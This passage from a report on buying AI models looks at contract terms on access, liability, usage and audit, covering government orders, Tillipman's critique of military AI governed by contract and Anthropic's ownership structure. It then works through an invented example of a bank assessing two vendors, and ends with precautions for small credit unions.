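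Government orders weaken almost every promise about access. OpenAI accepts no liability for failures caused by "governmental action", and Anthropic's exclusion is broader, covering anything beyond its reasonable control. OpenAI's exclusion doesn't cover payment obligations, so unless the hospital has negotiated a pause in fees, it might have to keep paying towards its minimum commitment while a government order keeps it from using the model.

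### Promises passed down a chain

A vendor's promise is harder to enforce when the vendor depends on another company to keep it. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the federal AI clause that GSA drafted in March 2026, the company would have had to certify that its AI supplier complied with every provision. Its only contract with that supplier would be a standard click-through API agreement that it could not negotiate.

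The company might be unable to check what it was certifying, and it couldn't force the supplier to comply. The draft clause was written to override the supplier's terms of service, but a contract normally binds only those who agree to it, and the supplier hadn't agreed to this one. If the agency wanted a use that the supplier forbade, the company could lose either its government contract or its access to the model.

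Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly bills the US government on the basis of a false certification can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Employees can bring these cases themselves, and whistleblowers filed 1,297 in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Baker Botts.

If the company billed the department $50,000 a month for a year, and a court treated the whole $600,000 as the government's loss, the company would owe $1.8 million before penalties. If it paid its AI supplier $5,000 a month, and their contract capped the supplier's liability at 12 months of fees, it could recover at most $60,000 from the supplier. It would probably recover nothing, because the supplier never promised to comply with the clause.

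Baker Botts may overstate how immediate the danger is. The firm itself notes that courts look at what a company believed when it billed the government, and that calling a requirement "material" doesn't settle whether it was, so an honest mistake about a supplier is not automatically fraud. GSA has also softened the clause since March. But the government contractor is still responsible for technology that another company controls.

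A hospital's records supplier might promise 90 days' notice before Claude is removed from the software, while Anthropic has to give the supplier only 30. The supplier can then keep its promise only if Anthropic gives more notice than it has to. Otherwise, the hospital has a claim for damages against the supplier, which may not have much money.

Obligations pass down the chain more easily than rights. For example, the clause that Law Insider reproduces binds the software firm's customers to Anthropic's terms without giving them any claim against Anthropic. The hospital should therefore ask the supplier to show, for each important promise, the matching term in the supplier's contract with the AI vendor. If there isn't one, the hospital can ask what the supplier would do instead, such as keeping a second model ready.

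### Tillipman's case against regulation by contract

The US government has used contracts to govern military AI. Tillipman (2026), who directs the government procurement law programme at George Washington University, calls this "regulation by contract" in *Military AI Policy by Contract* and argues that it is inadequate.

A contract binds only the parties, who can negotiate it in private, whereas legislators debate a statute in public and it applies to everyone until they change it. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal hours after the Defense Secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. By 2 March, after a public backlash, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced amendments on social media. Tillipman argues that without the deal's full text, outsiders can't tell how its restrictions work or whether anyone can enforce them.

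She also doubts the wording of one amendment, which forbids the "intentional" use of OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance. If an analyst asked the system to summarize a foreign suspect's messages and got profiles of the Americans who wrote to him, the government could argue that it never intended to monitor them. The agreement ties its limits to existing laws and policies, which the government interprets first. A company that disagrees will usually get an answer months or years after the disputed use.

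Tillipman does not think a right to end the contract solves this either, because by the time a vendor withdraws its model, the use it objected to has already happened. The vendor may also be unable to withdraw, and she cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

She finds technical controls more promising because they can stop a forbidden use as it happens. OpenAI says it runs the Pentagon's models only in the cloud, updates its own classifiers and keeps cleared staff involved. But if a filter blocks a use that the contract allows as lawful, it isn't clear whether the filter or the contract prevails.

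The argument for contracts is that they are available now. Where no statute limits what the armed forces may do with AI, a contract term is often the only specific limit. Contracts can also secure the technical controls that Tillipman prefers by giving the vendor the right to keep running its filters. The parties can also change a contract quickly. OpenAI announced its surveillance amendment within days, which few legislatures could match, but the parties can remove a term just as quickly.

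Tillipman's argument is convincing as a case for legislation. People the military might monitor don't get to negotiate the contract, and their protection shouldn't depend on which vendor wins it. The argument is less convincing as a reason not to sign good contracts in the meantime, and she acknowledges that existing law still applies regardless of the contract's terms.

### What carries over to private buyers

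Her points about timing apply fully to a hospital. Damages come long after doctors have had to work without the model, and ending the contract doesn't restore access to it. Her point about layers also applies, because a hospital that buys through a software firm may find that someone else holds the rights it needs. So does her preference for technical controls, because a hospital that removes patients' names before sending a prompt doesn't have to rely on the vendor's promise about how it will handle them.

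In Tillipman's example, the buyer interprets the rules and the vendor has to accept the result. A hospital is usually in the vendor's position, since Anthropic can suspend the hospital if it reasonably believes the hospital broke the usage policy. Like OpenAI, the hospital needs a definition of the disputed term, but to protect itself from the seller.

Her argument about democracy applies least here, because two organisations can reasonably agree between themselves on compensation for an outage. Patients have a stake in what happens to their records and take no part in the negotiation, but health-privacy law already gives them some protection.

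### What Anthropic's ownership adds

A buyer can also look at who controls the vendor. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty is legally binding, but Delaware law doesn't let customers sue to enforce it.

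Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. Through a holding company, the seven co-founders own a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. They keep that vote even if they give away most of their other shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The vote lapses if the number of co-founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The Trust has no end date. Amazon and Google, which both sell access to Claude, hold shares that normally carry no votes.

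The Trust is less independent than this suggests. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

Even so, the structure makes Anthropic's safety commitments somewhat more believable, because outside shareholders can't vote to drop a costly safety rule. It doesn't make a hospital's access more secure, since directors who took the company's purpose seriously might withdraw a model they thought dangerous, however many hospitals relied on it. When safety and continued access conflict, a customer should expect Anthropic to choose safety.

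A hospital may learn more about whether the service will last from the filing's financial details. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. It can easily afford to pay capped damages. But it has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, about six times its cash, so its longer-term position depends on continued growth.

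### Buying power

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that neither buying shares nor paying for a subscription gives people much say over Anthropic's decisions. That is true of votes, but large customers can influence a vendor in other ways. Anthropic's terms allowed its 30-day retention rule, so customers had no contractual right to stop it. Anthropic still announced an alternative less than three months after the rule took effect, because customers had objected.

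Lost sales may have helped persuade the company. Mowshowitz describes its third-quarter revenue growth of 45 per cent as a slowdown, and lists the retention rule among the likely reasons, along with customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Nobody can tell from the growth figure alone how much revenue the rule cost.

A large buyer can also get different wording. The US government has its own version of the OpenAI agreement, which GSA approved on 30 April 2026.

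| Subject | Public version, May 2025 | Government version, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material change to the terms | OpenAI gives notice, normally 30 days | Both sides have to sign |
| Weaker security measures | Five business days to leave, from the update | Five business days, from when the customer learns of it |
| Discontinued service | No specific refund | Refund of unused fees |
| Service during a dispute | No promise to continue | OpenAI keeps working |
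| Sale of OpenAI's business | The contract can move to the new owner on 30 days' notice | The customer has to approve |
| Government action stops the service | No liability | No liability |

Some of these differences come from procurement law, which OpenAI must follow to sell to federal agencies. But even the federal government did not get OpenAI to accept liability for government action.

Private buyers are making some progress too. Shelkey (2026) reports in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* that more deals now include accuracy thresholds and duties to fix poor results, and that sophisticated buyers are pressing for audit rights and liability tied to outcomes. Shelkey leads the technology contracts practice at the law firm Morgan Lewis, so this is a practitioner's impression rather than a count, and probably reflects large deals more than small ones.

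A single hospital has less bargaining power than some other customers, but it can reuse terms they negotiated. The government version of OpenAI's terms is public, so a hospital that wants the five-day period to start when it learns of a security change can propose wording that OpenAI has already accepted.

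## A worked vendor assessment

A mid-sized American bank wants an AI model to answer customers' questions and check the bank's own software for security flaws. It has narrowed the choice to two vendors. Alder sells a finished chat application built on its own model. Birch sells API access to a model, which the bank would connect to its own software. The bank, both vendors and every figure about them are invented.

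### Ranking the uses

The bank starts by working out what it would lose if the model disappeared tomorrow.

| Use | What happens without the model | Loss per day (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of lost cards and suspected fraud | 500 customers a day wait longer, and thieves spend an average of $140 more from each account | $70,000 |
| Other customer questions | An outside call centre answers 11,000 a day at $10 each | $110,000 |
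| Security checks on new code | Ten contractors do the work at $2,000 a day each | $20,000 |

The total is $200,000 a day. The bank ranks fraud reports first, even though other questions cost more in total, because the harm begins within minutes. Code checks come last because a software release can wait a day. They would rank higher in a long outage, as more security fixes would be waiting to be checked.

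The bank also has to look for AI that it didn't buy directly. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warns that any software supplier can switch on a powerful new model overnight, before its customers have assessed it. If the outside call centre also uses Alder's model, it may be unable to help when the bank loses access to it.

### Setting pass-or-fail conditions

Some defects should rule out a vendor however good the rest of its offer is. The bank can identify them by asking whether it would still refuse the product at half the price. It would accept a clumsy dashboard for that discount, but not a vendor that could withdraw its service before the bank had a replacement.

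The bank needs 60 days to test and approve another model, and its board won't accept a supplier failure that could cost more than $5 million. Under its standard terms, Alder can end the contract on 7 days' notice. That would leave the bank without a model for 53 days, at a cost of $10.6 million, so the bank requires at least 60 days' notice.

The buyer sets one condition in each of the five areas it is assessing. If it set thirty, every vendor would fail some and staff would get used to granting exceptions.

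In the table, a vendor scores 1 if it fails the condition, 3 if it meets the condition, and 5 if its evidence goes beyond it.

| Area and weight | Evidence for 1 (fail) | Evidence for 3 (pass) | Evidence for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access, 30% | A salesperson's assurance, or notice of under 60 days | Agreed contract wording with at least 60 days' notice | The same, plus a full working day run successfully on the fallback |
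| Usage, 20% | The vendor's general usage policy | Both uses named in the draft order form, and a version for vetted customers that completes 80% of the bank's security tasks | The same, but the standard version completes 80% |
| Monitoring, 15% | A web page about privacy | Agreed limits for the exact model: 30 days' storage, and people read only flagged messages | The same, plus a log of each time a person opened the bank's data |
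| Audit, 15% | A certificate or a summary | A full assurance report under a year old that covers the product | The same, plus a right to inspect or join a pooled audit |
| Account security, 20% | A list of login options | The bank's own test, in which administrators can't log in without a passkey | The same, plus agreed terms on stolen credentials |

The monitoring condition names the exact model because a vendor's rules for one model can override its general promises, as Anthropic's 30-day storage rule did.

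### Collecting the evidence

The bank asks both vendors for the same documents and gives both models the same 400 old customer questions, with names and account numbers removed, and the same 200 security tasks from its own past software projects.

The bank keeps the test cases and correct answers private until the trial. US federal agencies follow a stricter version of this practice. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a memorandum usually called M-25-22, White House budget director Vought (2025) told them to run their independent evaluations on data that the vendor can't access and that closely resembles what the system will handle in use. A bank that tests a model on the vendor's servers can't completely hide the questions from the vendor.

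Both models do well on customer questions. On the security tasks, Alder's standard version completes 182 of 200, or 91 per cent. Birch's standard version completes only 124, because its filters block many of the others. The version that Birch reserves for vetted customers completes 176, or 88 per cent. Birch therefore meets the usage condition only if it approves the bank for that version, so the bank decides not to sign until it has the approval.

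Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract management for AI technology* warns that technical staff who test for vulnerabilities without going through the vendor's proper channels can set off its security alerts and interrupt the service. The bank therefore tells both vendors the dates of its tests and runs them from a separate account.

The results can also become outdated when the vendor changes its filters, and a completion rate measured in March could be wrong by April. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic plans to deploy its first countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, so customers may get no notice.

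### How an average hides a fatal defect

Two employees from different departments score the vendors separately. Where they disagree, they go back to the documents instead of splitting the difference.

| Area and weight | Alder (invented) | Birch (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Access, 30% | 1 | 3 |
| Usage, 20% | 5 | 3 |
| Monitoring, 15% | 5 | 5 |
| Audit, 15% | 3 | 3 |
| Account security, 20% | 5 | 3 |
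| Weighted average | 3.5 | 3.3 |

Alder has the higher average even though it could leave the bank without a model for 53 days. It loses 0.6 points to Birch for its poor notice period and gains 0.4 on usage and 0.4 on account security. But excellent login security doesn't help a customer whose card is stolen after Alder has stopped serving the bank.

Changing the weights doesn't solve this. If the bank raised the weight of access to 40 per cent and cut the others in proportion, Birch would lead by 3.3 to 3.1. But the ranking would then depend on a number somebody in procurement had chosen, and a manager who preferred Alder could change it back. Under the pass-or-fail rule, the bank can't sign with Alder on its current terms, whatever the weights are.

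The bank can still negotiate with a vendor that fails a condition. The bank tells Alder which clause ruled it out, and Alder agrees to 60 days' notice. This raises Alder's access score to 3 and its average to 4.1.

### Pricing the remaining risk

Sixty days' notice would not help against a government order like the one that took Fable 5 away for 18 days. The bank can put a rough price on that risk:

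expected yearly loss = yearly probability × days lost × loss per day

If there is a 10 per cent chance each year of losing $200,000 a day for 18 days, the expected annual loss is 0.10 × 18 × $200,000, or $360,000. A fallback that cut the daily loss to $40,000 would reduce the expected annual loss to $72,000.

The bank could have that fallback with Birch because it would build the software around Birch's API itself. It could send routine questions to an older model from another company while its own staff took the fraud reports. Alder's application works only with Alder's model, so the bank would need to build a separate standby application to have the same fallback. That would cost $500,000 a year and make Alder the more expensive choice at every probability in the table below.

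Alder charges $1.9 million a year. Birch costs $2.1 million, of which $150,000 pays for the fallback.

| Yearly chance of an 18-day loss | Alder: price plus expected loss | Birch: price plus expected loss | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,972,000 | $2,114,400 | Alder, by $142,400 |
| 10% | $2,260,000 | $2,172,000 | Birch, by $88,000 |
| 20% | $2,620,000 | $2,244,000 | Birch, by $376,000 |

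The two vendors cost the same at a probability of about 7 per cent, so the bank only needs to judge whether the true probability is above or below that.

Even that is hard to judge for a rare event. Suppose the estimate of 10 per cent comes from a single 18-day loss in ten years of service, counting each vendor's years separately. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the yearly chance then runs from about 0.3 to 45 per cent, which includes every row of the table. The interval also assumes that the years are independent and that conditions stay the same. But one government order could affect several vendors at once, and officials who have issued one such order may be more or less willing to issue another. The figure of 18 days is just as uncertain, since it comes from one case.

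The fallback might not work either. If it failed completely one time in four, Birch's average daily loss would be $80,000 and its lead at 10 per cent would shrink from $88,000 to $16,000.

The worst loss is a better guide here than the average, because the bank will never lose $360,000 in a year from such an event. With Alder, it would lose nothing in most years and $3.6 million in a bad one. Birch would reduce the loss in a bad year to $720,000 if the fallback worked. The bank chooses Birch to limit that loss, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance without knowing the exact chance of a fire. A larger bank that could easily absorb $3.6 million might reasonably choose Alder, which scored better in two areas and costs less to buy.

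### Negotiating with prices attached

The bank can use the same formula to decide which requests are worth pressing. It would like Birch to stop charging during a long outage. Without the fallback, Birch's fee is $1.95 million a year, or about $96,000 for an 18-day outage. At a 10 per cent annual chance of such an outage, the clause is worth roughly $9,600 a year. The bank asks for it but wouldn't give up anything important to get it.

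The bank cares more about Birch's weaker scores. It asks for agreed terms on stolen credentials and a separate account for security work, so that a flag on a code check can't cut off the customer-service assistant. It also asks Birch to name the vetted version in the order form. Birch accepts all of this but refuses to raise its liability cap, so the bank looks for insurance against a data breach.

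In return, Birch wants a three-year minimum commitment. M-25-22 lists minimum spending and fixed contract lengths among the practices that tie customers to one vendor, and suggests that agencies can favour vendors that avoid them. The bank offers a one-year term and agrees to act as a reference for other customers. Birch may be flexible, because large customers have been pushing back. In *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting*, Palazzolo reports hearing many stories of big companies renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers.

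The bank's lawyers can take some clauses from the Intellectual Property Owners Association's *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (2026). It provides 59 pages of model wording drafted from the customer's side, with weaker versions to offer if the vendor refuses the original.

Birch approves the bank for the vetted version in the tenth week, and the bank signs.

### Dates and events for review

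On the day it signs, the bank schedules the next reviews. Every three months it reruns the security tasks and customer questions and tries the fallback for a working day. It repeats the whole assessment 120 days before renewal, which leaves 60 days to negotiate and the 60 days it needs to replace Birch.

Some events can't wait for those dates. The bank repeats the relevant part of the assessment within ten working days if:

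- Birch changes the model, its filters or its storage rules
- another company agrees to buy Birch
- a government restricts any vendor's frontier model
- Birch reports a security breach, or somebody steals one of the bank's keys
- the bank wants the assistant to do something new, such as moving money.

The last event is the easiest to miss because nothing changes at the vendor. An assistant that only answers questions can fail for an hour without much harm, but one that makes payments might stop halfway through them.

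The bank also decides in advance that it will leave the vendor if the model completes less than 80 per cent of the security tasks in two consecutive quarterly tests. M-25-22 recommends such "sunset criteria" where practicable, and mentions changes in costs, needs or model performance as possible reasons for leaving. Without a figure agreed beforehand, staff who have grown used to a product tend to find reasons to keep it.

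### What published guidance omits

The bank could have started from one of three well-known public documents. They are useful for testing, audit and data, but none would have led it to the 60-day condition or the $3.6 million loss.

M-25-22 is the most practical on leaving a vendor. It tells federal agencies to write contracts that protect them against lock-in, for example by making data and models portable. It also encourages them to require a return to the previous version if a new one performs badly. But its closeout steps begin when the agency decides not to extend the contract. A line in a passage on intellectual property and government data asks agencies to ensure that the components needed to run a system stay available for as long as necessary, but given its context, it reads more like advice on licences than a plan for an interruption. The memorandum doesn't cover suspension by the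 vendor or a government order. When President Trump told agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, M-25-22 gave them no procedure for replacing a model at once.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are stronger on audit. A public buyer can inspect the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, interview its staff and visit its premises. If the audit finds a breach, the buyer owes the supplier no fee for the audit. The clauses also require a way for the buyer's staff to stop the system safely, but they don't address the supplier stopping it. They include no uptime target, exit period or substitute service. They mention suspension only once, to bar a supplier from suspending its obligations because of a dispute over the audit fee.

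Part of that gap is deliberate, because buyers are meant to attach the clauses to a main contract that covers matters such as payment and liability. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells still criticises the clauses because the annex on accuracy is blank and the one on robustness and security is nearly blank, which leaves the hardest decisions to the buyer. Sanchez-Graells argues that only a few skilled, well-funded buyers could fill in the annexes properly, and that those buyers hardly need the clauses. The criticism matters outside government too, since IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes the clauses as fast becoming a reference for private contracts.

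Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closest to addressing the bank's problem. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary and under revision. In a companion profile for generative AI, NIST suggests that organisations rehearse their response to failures at outside suppliers and test their fallbacks, which may include doing the work by hand. It also advises them to review contracts to avoid "arbitrary or capricious termination" of critical services. In the framework's online playbook, NIST adds that organisations should consider backup arrangements for vital outside systems.

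NIST does not specify how long an outage to prepare for or how to estimate its cost, and it provides no contract wording. Even a termination that is neither arbitrary nor capricious can leave the bank without a model, as when a vendor obeys a lawful order.

Banks also have their own rules. In 2023, three US regulators issued joint guidance on outside suppliers, covering everything from planning to termination (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). Bankers broadly like it, and the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) calls it a strong foundation. But it predates the access disputes of 2025 and 2026, and more specific rules may not arrive soon. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) says that regulators consider definitive guidance on generative AI impractical because the technology moves so fast, but that banks still have to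 face the risks.

### A buyer with no bargaining power

A credit union with 40 employees can't negotiate with Alder or Birch. It either clicks to accept the standard terms or gets AI inside software from a supplier that did the same. Ni (2026) reports in *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* that community banks depend on vendors to keep up with AI, and that their executives want regulatory standards to address the added risk.

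Industry groups have also asked regulators to accommodate the practical limits that banks face with dominant cloud and AI vendors, according to the American Fintech Council (2026). Such an accommodation would spare a small bank criticism for failing to get an audit right that no vendor would give it. But it could also weaken the bank's best negotiating argument, which is that its regulator insists on the term.

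In the meantime, the credit union can choose between sets of standard terms even if it can't change them. It can also make up for many of the missing promises with its own precautions.

| Area | What a large buyer negotiates | What the credit union can do |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Long notice and a pause in fees | Pay monthly with no minimum spend, and keep a second vendor's account ready |
| Usage | Its uses named in the order form | Stick to uses that the published policy plainly allows, and save a dated copy |
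| Monitoring | Limits on who reads its data | Remove names and account numbers before sending anything |
| Audit | A right to inspect | Read the assurance report and test the model on its own past cases |
| Account security | Shared costs if a key is stolen | Require passkeys, set a low spending limit and give each system its own key |

These precautions can be cheap. Suppose losing its AI model would cost the credit union $1,500 a day, again an invented figure. Eighteen days without the model would cost $27,000, so a 10 per cent chance of that each year gives an expected cost of $2,700 a year. A second account that cut the daily cost to $500 would save an expected $1,800 a year. If opening and testing the account cost $300 in staff time, it would be worth having even at a 2 per cent chance, because the expected saving would be $360 a year.

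The credit union can also ask its software suppliers for information, which they can give much more easily than a concession. Forrester recommends asking which models a product uses, where the data goes and what the supplier plans to adopt over the next 12 to 24 months. Suppliers may not reply to one small customer, but they will probably answer thirty credit unions that send the same questions through their trade association.

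The association could share the rest of the work. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes 230 voluntary controls meant to suit community banks and credit unions as well as large firms. Forty employees can't carry out 230 controls alongside their normal jobs. The framework's questionnaire on how far a firm has adopted AI is a more realistic place to start. The association could then work out once, for all its members, which controls matter most.

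A small buyer can also avoid relying on the model for essential work. The credit union might let AI draft answers about opening hours and mortgage paperwork, but leave reports of stolen cards to the employees who handle them now.
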